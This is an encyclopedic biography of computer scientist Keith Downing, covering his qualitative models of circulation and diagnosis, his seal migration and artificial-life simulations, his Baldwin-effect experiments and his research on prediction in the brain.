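# Keith Downing: career, research and teaching in bio-inspired artificial intelligence

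## Education and early work on modelling living systems, 1983–1995

Keith L. Downing is an American computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He studies how intelligence arises in brains and machines, mainly by simulating the evolution, growth and learning of neural networks. MIT Press has published his two books on the subject, *Intelligence Emerging* (2015) and *Gradient Expectations* (2023). Before studying brains, he spent about a decade modelling other living systems, first the heart and blood vessels and later the animals of the Barents Sea.

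A neural network is a system of simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends a signal on. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network computes.

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats this over many generations.

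Researchers in artificial life, or ALife, study living processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. They might, for example, write a program in which simulated creatures feed, breed and compete, and watch which kinds survive.

Emergence is the formation of global patterns from purely local interactions. A flock of starlings, for example, turns together although each bird responds only to its neighbours. Downing writes on his NTNU homepage that artificial life rests on this concept, and that intelligence also emerges from local interactions among many neurons.

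### Education and first posts

Downing received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Bucknell University in Pennsylvania in 1983. On an older homepage at NTNU, he recalls that he had "always been drawn to living systems" but chose mathematics because it was fun, and that he became interested in artificial intelligence in 1982. He moved to the University of Oregon in 1983 and worked there as a teaching and research assistant until he received his PhD in computer science in 1990. *Curriculum Vitae* also lists summer internships at Hewlett Packard (1984) and at Xerox's PARC research centre in Palo Alto (1987). He held a postdoctoral post at Linköping University in Sweden in 1990–92. He then joined the research institute SINTEF in Trondheim, where he worked on automatic control in 1992–93 and environmental modelling in 1993–95.

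At Oregon, Downing worked with a computer model of human circulation that Nils Peterson and Kenneth Campbell had developed. He considers this lucky because it showed him "concrete links between mathematics, computer science and biology", and he says he still looks for that combination in his research and teaching.

### Diagnosis by signs

Most of his Oregon work is in qualitative reasoning, which describes a system in terms such as "rises" and "falls" instead of exact numbers. Kuipers (1984) gave the field one of its standard forms, which represents a mechanism as a set of parameters with constraints among them. The program represents the mechanism's behaviour as a series of time-points, recording at each one only which values are larger than others and which way each is moving. The approach suits medicine, where experts often explain causes in these terms and many quantities are hard to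 measure in a given patient.

Downing (1987), in *Diagnostic Improvement Through Qualitative Sensitivity Analysis and Aggregation*, his first paper for the US national conference on AI, treats the circulation as a simple electrical circuit. Pressure plays the part of voltage and blood flow the part of current:

P = RQ

Q = G(P₀ − P)

Here P is arterial pressure, Q is the heart's output of blood, R is the total resistance of the vessels, G is how strongly the heart contracts, and P₀ is the highest pressure it can produce.

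Suppose that R rises because an artery has clogged, while G and P₀ stay the same. By the second equation, pressure and flow must then move in opposite directions. If pressure fell, flow would rise, but by the first equation, higher resistance and higher flow would raise pressure, a contradiction. If pressure held steady, flow would too, and the higher resistance would again raise pressure. Pressure must therefore rise and flow must fall. For example, with G = 1 and P₀ = 120, raising R from 2 to 3 raises pressure from 80 to 90 and lowers flow from 40 to 30. A doctor reasons in the opposite direction, inferring a clogged artery from high pressure and low flow.

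Diagnostic programs of the time tended to use either experts' rules of thumb, which were quick but explained little, or reasoning from a causal model, which explained more but took much longer. Downing derived the quick rules from the causal model. His procedure raises and then lowers R, G and P₀ one at a time, finds the resulting signs of P and Q, and stores them in a table that maps symptoms to faults. Filling the table takes six runs. In these runs, G and P₀ have the same effects on pressure and flow, so the program can merge them into a single "heart strength" and separate them only if the fault is in the heart.

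The exact sensitivity of pressure to resistance, the percentage change in P for a one per cent change in R, is 1/(1 + GR). Downing's method uses only the sign of this value, which is positive. This avoids a good deal of algebra but leaves some results ambiguous. If the heart grows stronger while resistance drops, flow certainly rises, but the change in pressure can't be determined from the signs alone. The paper's worked results all come from this two-equation loop, and it includes no trial on patients.

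Ambiguity increases quickly as a model grows. In *Assumption Management in Qualitative Medical Diagnosis* (1988), Downing and Jeff Shrager, who worked at Xerox PARC, calculated that ten possible faults acting on one symptom allow more than 50,000 logically possible explanations. They built their program on a system by the AI researcher Johan de Kleer that tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions. To reduce the number of explanations, they added assumptions that a doctor would normally leave unspoken. In their small example, a high cardiac output has five possible explanations, and two remain once the program assumes that blood volume matters more than the stretchiness of the veins and that the patient has only one fault. They also point out that what counts as a fault depends on the specialist. A clogged artery is a fault to a cardiologist but a symptom to a dietician, who would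 look for the cause in cholesterol.

### What a circulation is for

Judging whether a change is good or bad requires knowing the purpose involved as well as the sign of the change. In the illustration above, the fall in blood flow harms a working muscle, which needs oxygen. If the narrowed vessels were in the skin of an animal in the cold, the same fall would conserve heat, because less blood would carry it to the surface. Explaining a part or a behaviour by its purpose is called teleology, the subject of Downing's (1990) dissertation, *The Use of Teleology in the Qualitative Evaluation and Explanation of Circulatory Systems*.

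De Kleer, in *Causal and Teleological Reasoning in Circuit Recognition*, had used the knowledge that a circuit is built for a purpose to help work out how it operates. Lizards, however, were not designed, and physiologists disagree about which of their functions matter most. In *The Qualitative Criticism of Circulatory Models Via Bipartite Teleological Analysis*, a journal paper on the dissertation work, Downing (1990) traces the arguments over reptile hearts to this disagreement about purposes, since the data were hardly in dispute. Because reptiles "just do not make very good mammals", critics who took the mammal as the gold standard rated them poorly.

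The paper presents BIOTIC, short for "biology critic", a program that evaluates a circulatory system and then explains the result by the layout of its vessels. The user supplies a model of the system, an environment, a task such as swimming, and a purpose. The purpose is to transport, conserve, accumulate or get rid of something the blood carries, such as oxygen, carbon dioxide or heat. The user also chooses between a steady-state view of how the system performs when undisturbed and a regulatory view of how it adjusts to a disturbance. BIOTIC represents concentrations only as high, medium or low, and treats a mixture of high and low as medium. It scores each tissue from −1 to 1 by how closely its behaviour fits the purpose, then averages the scores.

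Downing's main test compares a reptile with a mammal. In his model of the reptile, the lungs and the body lie on parallel branches, so fresh blood from the lungs mixes with spent blood from the body before the heart pumps it out. In the mammal they lie in series, and the two kinds of blood do not mix. For steady-state oxygen transport, the mammal scores 1 and the reptile 0.5.

Under water the ranking reverses, and the reptile does better than the mammal. Blood that goes to unventilated lungs picks up no oxygen, while the reptile's tail, its main swimming muscle, needs more. The reptile can raise the resistance of its lungs and divert blood towards the tail, and it scores a full 1. The mammal cannot do this, because in a series circuit all the blood that flows through the lungs must also flow through the body, and the simulation stops at a contradiction. The reptile also does better after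 the dive, since it can send extra blood to the lungs to clear carbon dioxide.

These results agree with a 1987 study by the physiologist Warren Burggren. Downing took the agreement as evidence that signs and purposes are enough to reproduce expert criticism without detailed measurements. The evidence is fairly weak, because Burggren's study was also Downing's main example when he set out the two views that BIOTIC uses. The program can clearly reproduce the physiologists' argument, but this does not show whether it would do as well on an animal they had not discussed. Downing thought the method was closer to biology teaching than to medical diagnosis, and noted that using it for teaching put no lives at risk.

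### Healthy parts that look broken

In Linköping he returned to diagnosis, now working on the difficulties caused by timing. In the standard method, which came from electronics, a program predicts how a working device should behave and flags as suspect the components behind any prediction that the measurements contradict. Applied to a body, this method can wrongly implicate healthy organs. Downing and Widman (1991) observe in *Extending Model-Based Diagnosis to Medicine* that the body constantly corrects itself, so a sound mechanism may violate the model's equations because it has not started to respond yet or because its response has worn off. They call such a mechanism dormant rather than faulty.

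Their example is a patient with a haemorrhage, modelled with ten variables and eight mechanisms. The pressure sensors in the arteries respond at once but adapt after about a day, while the kidneys take two hours or more to start retaining salt and reducing urine. The kidneys therefore look faulty one hour after the bleeding starts, and the pressure sensors look faulty a day and a half later. Comparing measurements from different times gives reason to treat both as dormant rather than faulty, which leaves three suspects.

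One more measurement, of the fluid outside the patient's cells, is enough to choose among them. At a day and a half, urine output is 30 per cent below normal and fluid intake is normal, so this volume should be about 30 per cent above normal if the patient is losing no fluid elsewhere. Blood pressure is 5 per cent below normal, which implies a volume 25 per cent below normal. The measurement matches the second figure, so the patient is losing fluid through bleeding, heavy sweating or diarrhoea. This reasoning assumes that every fault began at the same moment and then persisted, and Downing and Widman had yet to run the full step-by-step diagnosis on Widman's simulator.

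Downing's 1992 paper for the national AI conference turned this approach into a more general method. The method applies ordinary fault-finding to steady-state equations at selected moments, then uses models of the body's regulation to connect the separate diagnoses into an account of how the illness developed. It can detect faults that do not last throughout the diagnosis, which the 1991 rules excluded. It also extends an existing technique for choosing the most informative next measurement, a task left for future work in the earlier paper.

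### From single bodies to populations

At SINTEF, Downing turned to environmental questions, such as how many animals a tanker's oil spill in the Barents Sea would reach. Seals gather in fjords in winter and along the ice edge in summer, so a simple estimate that spreads animals evenly over the map does not reflect where they are. *An Object-Oriented Data-Driven Migration Model* (Downing, 1996) describes MIGMOD, a program that moves several hundred simulated animals over a grid of habitats and records when their paths cross the drifting oil. *Object-oriented migration modelling for biological impact assessment*, by Downing and Reed, presented the same model to ecologists.

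MIGMOD makes no attempt to explain how a seal navigates. It relies on field data about where each age and sex group goes, when it arrives and how long it stays. When an animal is due to leave a site, the program gives each permitted type of next site a weight and makes a random choice that favours the higher weights:

W = ((f − n)/f) × ((t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁))

Here f is the number of visits the animal should make in a season, n is the number it has made so far, t is its estimated arrival time, and t₁ and t₂ are the first and last arrival times of the season. A female ringed seal makes about 60 feeding visits a season. If she has made 30 by the midpoint, another feeding visit has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If she has made only 15, the weight is 0.375. The higher weight makes an animal that falls behind schedule more likely to catch up.

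Downing simulated a spill of 1,000 tons of crude oil near Bear Island, south of Svalbard, on two different dates.

| Ringed seals | Share exposed, 1 April spill | Share exposed, 10 June spill | Total exposure, April | Total exposure, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding females | 2% | 3% | 2.6 hours | 0.056 hours |
| Breeding males | 3% | 7% | 7.76 hours | 0.161 hours |
| Immature seals | 1.5% | 8.5% | 3.48 hours | 0.33 hours |

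In June the males and the young were leaving the fjords for the ice edge, so more of them met the oil, but they crossed it quickly, at 5 kilometres an hour. In April the seals were wandering around their winter sites when the oil drifted in, and they stayed in it longer. The counts are small, and the rise among females is one animal in a hundred. The simulated seals do not try to avoid oil, which probably lengthens the April exposures.

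BIOTIC judged a whole circulation against a purpose that the user chose. A seal population has no such purpose, so its pattern on the map has to be explained as the sum of many individual journeys. In MIGMOD, though, the animals ignore one another, apart from mothers and pups, and the large-scale pattern comes mostly from the field data. Downing wanted a model in which seals and birds would follow fish, polar bears would follow seals, and feeding would change the numbers of prey. He also contributed to a model of carbon in the Greenland Sea that combines ocean currents, carbon chemistry and plankton ecology (Slagstad, Downing and colleagues, 1999). In the simulated ecosystems he built after moving to NTNU, the organisms both interact and evolve.

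## Artificial life, evolving neural networks and Intelligence Emerging, 1996–2015

Downing's CV dates his first course at NTNU to 1996, a year after he left SINTEF. The 2012 version lists him as a professor of computer science. In 1996 he attended a summer school on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, and in 1997 he visited a complex-systems research programme at the University of Michigan. Over the next two decades he moved from simulating ecosystems to simulating neural networks that evolve, grow and learn.

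### Plankton and insects

EUZONE (1997) is named after the euphotic zone, the sunlit upper layer of the sea where algae grow. On NTNU's *General Alife Information & Presentations* page, Downing explains that he chose plankton because they form the lowest level of the food web and also change the chemistry of the water, so their evolution should affect both the animals above them and the environment. Most artificial-life programs leave out physical constraints, but EUZONE combines detailed models of the water's physics and chemistry with genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of symbols, and genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs.

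In the simulations, evolution produced a group of photosynthesizing organisms that travelled up and down through the water. They changed its chemistry enough to open a niche for others, such as bottom-feeders that need oxygen. Downing and Zvirinsky (1999) acknowledge in *The Simulated Evolution of Biochemical Guilds* that the photosynthesizers did not go on to regulate their environment.

EUZONE also led Downing to a simpler question about how insect larvae spread their emergence over several days when those emerging on the same day must share that day's food. No single day is best for all of them, because crowding leaves less food for each. The theory of ideal free distributions predicts that the share of larvae emerging on a day will match that day's share of the food. In Downing's simulations, 1,000 larvae reached this pattern in fewer than 20 generations. When he added two sexes and made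 the males depend on finding females, the males evolved to emerge a few time steps earlier, as the males of many real insects do. These patterns came from competition among the simulated insects, unlike those in MIGMOD, which came from field data.

### Gaia and natural selection

Gaia theory, which the atmospheric chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis put forward in the 1970s, holds that living things affect their environment in ways that help keep it suitable for life. Many evolutionary biologists objected that any such arrangement would break down, because microbes that spent no energy making a helpful chemical would outbreed those that did.

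Supporters of the theory reply that the global benefit can be a side effect of a trait that already benefits the organisms that have it. Some plankton make a substance that leads to cloud formation, which cools the climate. The benefit they get from the cooler climate is about a billion times too small to make up for the resources they use to make the substance. But the substance also keeps the plankton from losing water, and that benefit is enough for natural selection to favour it.

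Lovelock and Andrew Watson had illustrated the Gaia idea with Daisyworld, a simulated planet of black and white daisies that all grow best at 22.5 °C. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm a cold planet, and white ones reflect it and cool a hot planet, so the temperature stays nearly constant as the sun brightens. Downing and Peter Zvirinsky, of the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, thought Daisyworld gave Gaia little evolutionary support, because the modeller supplies both species in advance and one species at a time does all the regulating. They wanted to know whether a community could evolve from a single ancestor and regulate its environment together.

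In their Guild model, an organism's genes determine which of four chemicals it eats and which it excretes, and no organism can excrete what it eats. All organisms feed best when the chemicals around them are in the same target proportions. Each one slightly changes the mix in its own surroundings, which becomes richer in what it excretes and poorer in what it eats. Its feeding rate is multiplied by a satisfaction factor:

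S = e^(−kε)

Here ε is the average relative deviation of the local mix from the target, and k is how sensitive the organisms are to it. With k = 0.25, an average deviation of 40 per cent reduces feeding by about 10 per cent.

The main run starts with 100 identical organisms that eat the second chemical and excrete the first. The target mix is 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The organisms all compete for one food, so the population falls below 50 and stays there for about 100 generations. Mutants with other diets have an advantage, and the diets slowly diversify. After more than 300 generations, an organism appears that eats only the first chemical, which is by then abundant. It multiplies quickly, its waste feeds the others, and the population passes 900. The mix then approaches the target. Downing and Zvirinsky sharply changed the inflow of chemicals at generations 400 and 600, but the error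 is near 10 per cent between those generations and about 20 per cent or less afterwards.

No organism in the model aims at this result. If too many organisms eat the fourth chemical, it becomes scarce around them, and they feed less well than organisms with other diets. Their numbers then fall until the chemical recovers. Regulation can conflict with recycling. When Downing and Zvirinsky raised k from 0.1 to 0.4, the mix came closer to the target, but the population and the amount of recycling fell, because organisms avoided plentiful food if eating it worsened their surroundings.

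Downing and Zvirinsky concluded that ordinary selection on individuals is enough to explain this kind of self-organization. But the result depends on every organism having the same fixed preference. When they let preferences evolve, organisms came to prefer whatever mix they found, which hindered regulation. Their extension of Daisyworld had failed in the same way. The chemistry was also unrealistic, since an organism could turn any chemical into any other. Downing followed up with a paper on artificial chemistries.

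Later researchers have looked beyond individual selection to explain environmental regulation. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* accepts that natural selection at the usual scales contributes to regulation "in special cases", and adds mechanisms that act over larger scales of space and time. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects on the Earth system*, Boyle and colleagues (2025) simulate competition between whole chemical cycles, in which the more persistent cycles win even though they do not reproduce. They accept that local selection will often favour organisms that destabilize the planet's climate or chemistry. The Guild model therefore remains a demonstration that individual selection can produce regulation under favourable assumptions.

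### Learning as a guide to evolution

In 2001 Downing published *Reinforced Genetic Programming*, which combines genetic programming with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions work. He cited the paper in *Development and the Baldwin Effect* (2004) as one example of how learning can improve an evolutionary search. Software can do this by writing what an individual has learned directly into the genes it passes on, which animals almost certainly can't do. Downing became more interested in an indirect mechanism that might also work in nature.

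The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the Baldwin effect in 1896. The philosopher David Papineau, in *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, describes it as a trait becoming innate as a result of first being learned. Individuals whose inborn abilities are close to what is needed can learn the rest, so they survive and leave more offspring. Over many generations, chance mutations produce some individuals that have the ability from birth. These avoid the time and risk of learning, so they gradually take over. Learning only keeps the nearly right genes in the population long enough for better ones to arise, and nothing an animal learns enters its genes.

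Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in a computer model in 1987. Their organism is a network with 20 possible connections, each either present (1) or absent (0), which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Only one combination is useful and all the others are equally worthless, so nothing guides an ordinary evolutionary search toward it.

Hinton and Nowlan let each gene be a 1, a 0 or a wildcard. During its life, an organism fills in its wildcards at random up to 1,000 times and stops if it finds the right combination. An organism that succeeds after g guesses scores 20 − 19g/1,000, so one that needs 100 guesses scores 18.1 and one that needs 900 scores 2.9. In Downing's version of the rule, an organism that never succeeds scores 0.

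An organism with ten correct genes and ten wildcards has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on each guess, so 1,000 guesses give it about a 62 per cent chance of success. With 20 wildcards the chance is only about 0.1 per cent, and with a single wrong gene it is zero. Organisms with more correct genes therefore score better on average, and evolution can now improve them step by step. Wildcards are common at first, but correct genes then replace them.

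### Blueprints and recipes

In this model each gene sets one connection, so a learned value has an obvious place in the genome. Downing points out that a human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, while humans were then estimated to have 30,000 to 40,000 genes. Genes guide the brain's development, and no gene corresponds to a particular connection. Several researchers had concluded that development would weaken the Baldwin effect or make the model irrelevant to real brains.

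Downing tested this by adding development to Hinton and Nowlan's model. He called the result TRIDAP because it adapts by evolution, development and learning. Its genome holds a starting string and a set of rules for a simple Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time. The machine lengthens the string by following the rules, and the organism then guesses the remaining wildcards. Two rules, inserting a 1 after a 0 and a 0 after a 1, are enough to grow 010101… from a single 0.

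Evolution can thus use a blueprint, which lists almost the whole string in the genome, or a recipe, which grows the string from a short start. The table shows how many of Downing's 50 runs of each case found a solution, and of which kind. A solution means a perfect score within 50 generations for 20 cells, or a nearly perfect score within 100 generations for 40 cells.

| Target | 20 cells: recipes | 20 cells: blueprints | 40 cells: recipes | 40 cells: blueprints |
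|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… | 42 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| 0011… | 1 | 26 | 41 | 0 |
| Alternate cells fixed and random | 3 | 27 | 46 | 0 |
| Fully random | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 cells, blueprints win unless the pattern is very simple. With 40 cells they never win, because evolution can't get started. A random blueprint scores above zero only if each of its 40 cells is either correct or a wildcard. The chance is (2/3)⁴⁰, about one in 11 million, so a population of 1,000 would need more than 10,000 generations to find one. A recipe can fill the string with wildcards almost immediately, which gives evolution something to improve. When Downing removed development but kept learning, none of his 50 runs on the half-random 40-cell target produced an organism that scored above zero.

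The two strategies worked together when the target was fully random. Only one of 25 longer runs reached a nearly perfect score, but in 22 the genome held a partial blueprint of 5 to 30 cells and development filled in the rest, mostly with wildcards. Downing calls this scaffolding. Earlier simulations had documented only harmful effects of development on the Baldwin effect.

He did not claim to have answered the original objection. TRIDAP has no way to convert a learned detail into a growth recipe, and the learned values that do become innate are mostly in the blueprint part of the genome. The 40-cell runs also allow a million guesses, so an organism can keep as many as 18 wildcards with almost no loss of score, and there is little pressure to replace the last of them. The experiment gives good evidence that development can help a search get started, but much weaker evidence that it helps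 learned abilities become innate.

### The self-organizing-systems group

At NTNU, Downing led the self-organizing-systems group, whose other faculty members were Pinar Öztürk and Jørn Hokland. In *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a page about the group, he describes its main interest as the emergence of sophisticated behaviour in AI systems modelled on neuroscience. He calls systems shaped by evolution, development and learning together "tri-adaptive". He and his doctoral students Diego Federici and Boye Høverstad worked on building such systems, both to understand animal and human intelligence and to design networks for tasks such as navigation and general problem solving.

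The group held that engineers could not specify tens of thousands of neurons and connections in advance except by ad hoc methods, so evolution would have to find recipes for growing them. Downing also thought backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, was too limited for this purpose. It computes how each weight affects the output error and adjusts the weight to reduce that error, so it needs the correct output for every example, which animals and robots rarely get.

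Downing acknowledged that the alternative was slow. Each of the three processes can take hours or days of computer time, and combining them multiplies that time because every individual in every generation must grow up and learn before the program can score it. A population of 1,000 over 50 generations means 50,000 lifetimes, which would take almost five weeks on a single processor at one minute each.

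According to *Keith Downing's Research*, by about 2010 Pauline Haddow had joined the group's faculty, and Downing was working with summer students on software for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Scaling up to networks that could control such robots was still a stated goal.

### Learning before birth

TRIDAP's guessing is a very crude form of learning, so Downing next looked for the Baldwin effect in neural networks. *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, his 2009 overview of the simulations, won the best-paper award at the first Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Symposium. In *The Baldwin Effect in Developing Neural Networks* (2010), he proposed a different way for learned abilities to become innate. Neuroscientists had found that some new neurons form throughout life and that connections already adjust before birth, so growth and learning share many processes. Evolution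 might therefore only need to move more of this activity to before birth, when genes have more control and experience has less, without having to encode a learned connection in genes.

His BALKO program tests this with Kohonen networks, whose units compete to respond to each input. The winning unit and its neighbours then adjust their weights to match that input more closely. The genome sets the number of units at birth, from 5 to 20, and the learning rate. It also sets the starting connections, through a formula called the logistic map:

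x′ = Rx(1 − x)

The program applies the formula repeatedly, and the successive values of x determine which inputs a unit connects to. The connections form a regular or chaotic pattern, depending on R. During learning, the network can add a unit whenever no existing unit responds strongly to an input. A network scores well if its units share the inputs evenly and neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Learning effort lowers the score, and adding units lowers it more than adjusting weights does.

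Downing evolved 20 networks for 50 generations. In a typical run, the number of units at birth first drops, and networks rely on adding them later. After 20 to 25 generations, evolution finds better starting connections. The number of units at birth then rises sharply, and the networks add few during learning, though they adjust their weights slightly more than before.

The effect depends on how similar the inputs are. If they are very similar, a small network is good enough and the later shift rarely happens. If they are very different, having many units at birth helps from the start and the early reliance on learning never appears. The shift is less pronounced when averaged over 20 runs, partly because some populations never found good starting connections.

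*Heterochronous Neural Baldwinism* (2012) extends the idea to a network's weights. "Heterochronous" refers to a change in the timing of development. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity pass through parts of the brain and strengthen connections between neurons that fire together. This is Hebbian learning, which changes a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. In Downing's model, genomes encode patterns of such waves, which adjust some of a network's weights before backpropagation begins. The network, which has nine inputs and nine outputs, learns to predict the next state of a row of nine cells that switch on and off by a simple rule.

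Over 20 runs of 200 generations, learning effort rose and then declined, while fitness gradually increased. The waves' own contribution was small. An untrained network typically has an error of 0.35 to 0.45, which the waves reduced by an average of 0.020 in the first 50 generations and 0.027 in the last 50. The increase in this reduction is statistically significant but amounts to only about 2 per cent of the original error. More persuasive evidence comes from runs without the waves, in which learning effort stayed high throughout and fitness remained well below that of the main runs.

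Downing found a similar shift with random data, where the positions of the active inputs don't predict which outputs are active. The waves can't have been matching spatial structure there, and may have helped in a simpler way, for example by favouring outputs that are mostly zero. He also tried Hebbian learning in place of backpropagation. Development then often reduced the error by more than 30 per cent, but the networks could learn only very simple examples. He called the results "relatively weak" and gave more importance to the idea of a shift in timing.

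Both models penalize a network for learning but not for development, which favours the shift Downing was looking for. They show that evolution can produce this shift under those conditions, but not how often the conditions hold in nature. In *How Morphological Development Can Guide Evolution* (2017), Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard found that in simulated robots, the only useful traits to become innate were those that made a robot less sensitive to changes in its other traits.

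### Intelligence Emerging

Downing had sketched the theme of his first book in *Artificial Life and Natural Intelligence* (2004). He argues there that intelligence must be emergent, since no central controller runs the brain. One of his examples is a basketball player who dribbles to the right whenever a defender moves the other way. The defender always shifts his weight just before moving, so the neurons that detect the shift fire at almost the same time as those that start the dribble. The connection between them strengthens until the shift alone triggers the dribble, and the player reacts sooner. Each connection changes only in response to the neurons at its two ends.

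*Intelligence Emerging* (2015) examines the common but often vague claim that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon. It follows natural and artificial neural networks as they adapt on three time scales: evolution over generations, development in the individual, and learning during life. Downing's central argument is that two ideas from traditional AI, search and representation, are also needed to understand emergence. Search is the exploration of possible solutions, and representation is how a system encodes them. TRIDAP shows why the two belong together, because the same evolutionary search that fails on a 40-cell string when the genome must list every cell can succeed when the genome may hold a recipe instead.

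The first five of the book's twelve chapters introduce emergence, search, representation, evolutionary algorithms and neural networks. The next five cover knowledge in neural networks, search and representation in evolutionary algorithms, the evolution and development of the brain, the tuning of connections, and learning by trial and error. The eleventh covers evolving neural networks, on which Downing had written course notes in 2006. His papers cover much of the same material, including the growth of the brain in the 2004 article and reinforcement learning in the 2001 work. In the same period he was publishing on prediction in the brain, which became the subject of his second book.

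The last chapter, "Recognizing Emergent Intelligence", uses information theory to assess emergence in neural systems. One of Downing's goals for EUZONE had already been to use entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads over its possible states, to detect order emerging in an ecosystem. He later used entropy to measure the variety of diets in the Guild model and how evenly BALKO's units shared their inputs.

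## Research on prediction and Gradient Expectations, 2005–2023

In 2005 Downing attended a summer school in cognitive neuroscience at Dartmouth College and published *The Predictive Basis of Situated and Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest paper on prediction in his CV. Over the next two decades he wrote two long papers and a book on how brains predict and whether artificial networks could evolve to do the same.

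Situated and embodied AI starts with machines that sense and move in an environment and tries to build more advanced abilities on top. One idea behind it is cognitive incrementalism, the view that high-level thought arises directly from sensing and moving. Downing argued in 2005 that the predictions an animal needs for movement may also underlie its common-sense understanding of the world, and he restates this argument in his later papers. He doubted, however, that a single store of predictive knowledge could serve both purposes, because skills and conscious knowledge seem to depend on different parts of the brain.

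### Two kinds of prediction

Downing's 2008 paper *Predictive Models in the Brain*, which *Connection Science* published in 2009, compares five brain systems that neuroscientists had linked to prediction. It distinguishes declarative prediction, in which the brain forms a specific representation of what will happen next, from procedural prediction, in which the animal's actions suit what will happen next without such a representation.

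A person who sees lightning and thinks of thunder makes a declarative prediction, while a monkey that covers its ears after any bright flash makes a procedural one. The monkey's brain need not hold any state that represents thunder in particular, though an observer might say the monkey expects it. People use both kinds of prediction. A basketball player knows that a strong rebound and a quick pass often lead to a fast break. She can also feel whether her shot will go in as the ball leaves her fingers, without knowing which of her movements the feeling is based on.

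| Brain system | Kind of prediction | What learning links together |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Procedural | Recent sensations and an immediate movement |
| Basal ganglia | Procedural | Situations, actions and later rewards |
| Hippocampus | Declarative | Places or events, even with a delay between them |
| Neocortex | Declarative | Patterns in lower areas, by way of higher areas |
| Loop between thalamus and cortex | Declarative | Successive stages in perceiving one thing |

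The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps control fast movements. Its input cells combine signals that arrive after different delays, so each cell responds to a short stretch of the recent past. In Downing's example, a baseball outfielder sees the batter swing, sees the ball's direction 50 milliseconds later, hears the bat hit the ball at 250 milliseconds and feels slippery turf at 300. At 500 milliseconds, his cerebellum sends the signals that turn him toward the ball and plant his feet more steeply. If a movement causes pain, a separate set of fibres weakens the connections that were active just before the pain. These connections are easiest to change about 100 milliseconds after they carry a signal, which helps make up for the time the body takes to detect a mistake. The surviving connections produce movements that suit the moment when they take effect, without having to represent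 where the ball will land.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can predict further ahead. When a situation regularly comes before a reward, the situation begins to trigger the learning signal that the reward used to trigger. The brain can then learn about whatever came before that situation, and so on backwards, in a chain that in principle has no maximum length.

Declarative prediction needs a different circuit because it has to link one representation to another. Downing noticed that different researchers' models of the hippocampus, the neocortex and the thalamus shared a design, which he named the Generic Declarative Prediction Network. Such a network can learn, for example, that event A usually comes before event B. A low-level neuron that detects A activates a higher-level neuron, X, which sends weak signals back down to many low-level neurons, including the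 one for B. When B occurs, its neuron fires while X's signal is still arriving, and the connection from X to that neuron strengthens. X's connections to neurons that did not fire weaken. After enough repetitions, A activates X, and X activates the neuron for B before B happens.

This circuit depends on connections that run back down the hierarchy and between neighbours. The cerebellum and basal ganglia have few excitatory connections within a layer, so they are poorly suited to linking representations. The contrast is well argued, but much of it rests on computational models, which Downing chose because they explain mechanisms more thoroughly than experimental findings usually do. He calls their explanations unproven.

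### From finding the way to forming concepts

Downing spent 2011–12 as a visiting researcher in the neuroscience department of Oberlin College in Ohio, where the author note for *Gradient Expectations* also lists him as an affiliate scholar. At the end of that academic year he completed *Neural Predictive Mechanisms and Their Role in Cognitive Incrementalism* (Downing, 2012), published in 2013, which returns to his question from 2005. The paper compares the cerebellum and basal ganglia with the three declarative systems and examines how far prediction supports the incrementalist view.

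Downing begins with what he calls a naive argument: complex movement requires prediction, the brain predicts by mapping situations to actions, these mappings make up basic common sense, and common sense is the foundation of reasoning, so the demands of movement led to thought. He rejects the claim that the mappings make up common sense. A golfer's cerebellum may contain excellent predictive rules about her swing, but she can't inspect them. To find out what her body has learned, she would probably have to watch a video of herself and guess.

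His alternative begins with navigation. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. On a familiar route, a place cell begins to fire before the animal arrives, which Downing considers a clear case of declarative prediction. The brain can also run through the coming locations much faster than the animal can travel. Slow waves of 6 to 10 cycles a second pass through the hippocampus, and faster waves of 40 to 100 cycles a second ride on top of them. Each fast peak activates the next place cell in the sequence. At 80 cycles a second the peaks are 12.5 milliseconds apart, so the cells for the next four locations fire within 50 milliseconds of the first. Connections between neurons that fire this close together can strengthen, linking the separate locations into one group, or chunk.

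Downing suggests that the brain may have reused this machinery for abstract thought. He draws on the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who compares concepts to place cells in an open space. In a narrow corridor, different cells represent the same spot depending on which way a mouse is running. In an open arena, the cells also depend on direction at first, but as the mouse explores, one cell comes to represent the spot from every approach. Similarly, a person can reach a concept by many paths of reasoning. Knowledge in the basal ganglia seems to lack this flexibility; for example, people can often recall the fourth line of a song only by singing the first three.

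This is a much narrower version of cognitive incrementalism. It links thought to navigation rather than to movement in general, and the mechanism for linking events carries over rather than the skills, which stay inaccessible. The evidence for predictive place cells is strong. The step from places to concepts rests on Buzsáki's analogy, and Downing makes his conclusion conditional on that analogy being correct.

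### Why a moving animal must predict

*Gradient Expectations* (Downing, 2023) combines this neuroscience with Downing's older interest in evolving networks. The book came out in July 2023 and is open access. Its third chapter covers the cerebellum, hippocampus and basal ganglia and includes a section on procedural and declarative prediction. The following chapters cover artificial networks that learn by prediction, the evolution of predictive brains, and ways to evolve such networks in a computer.

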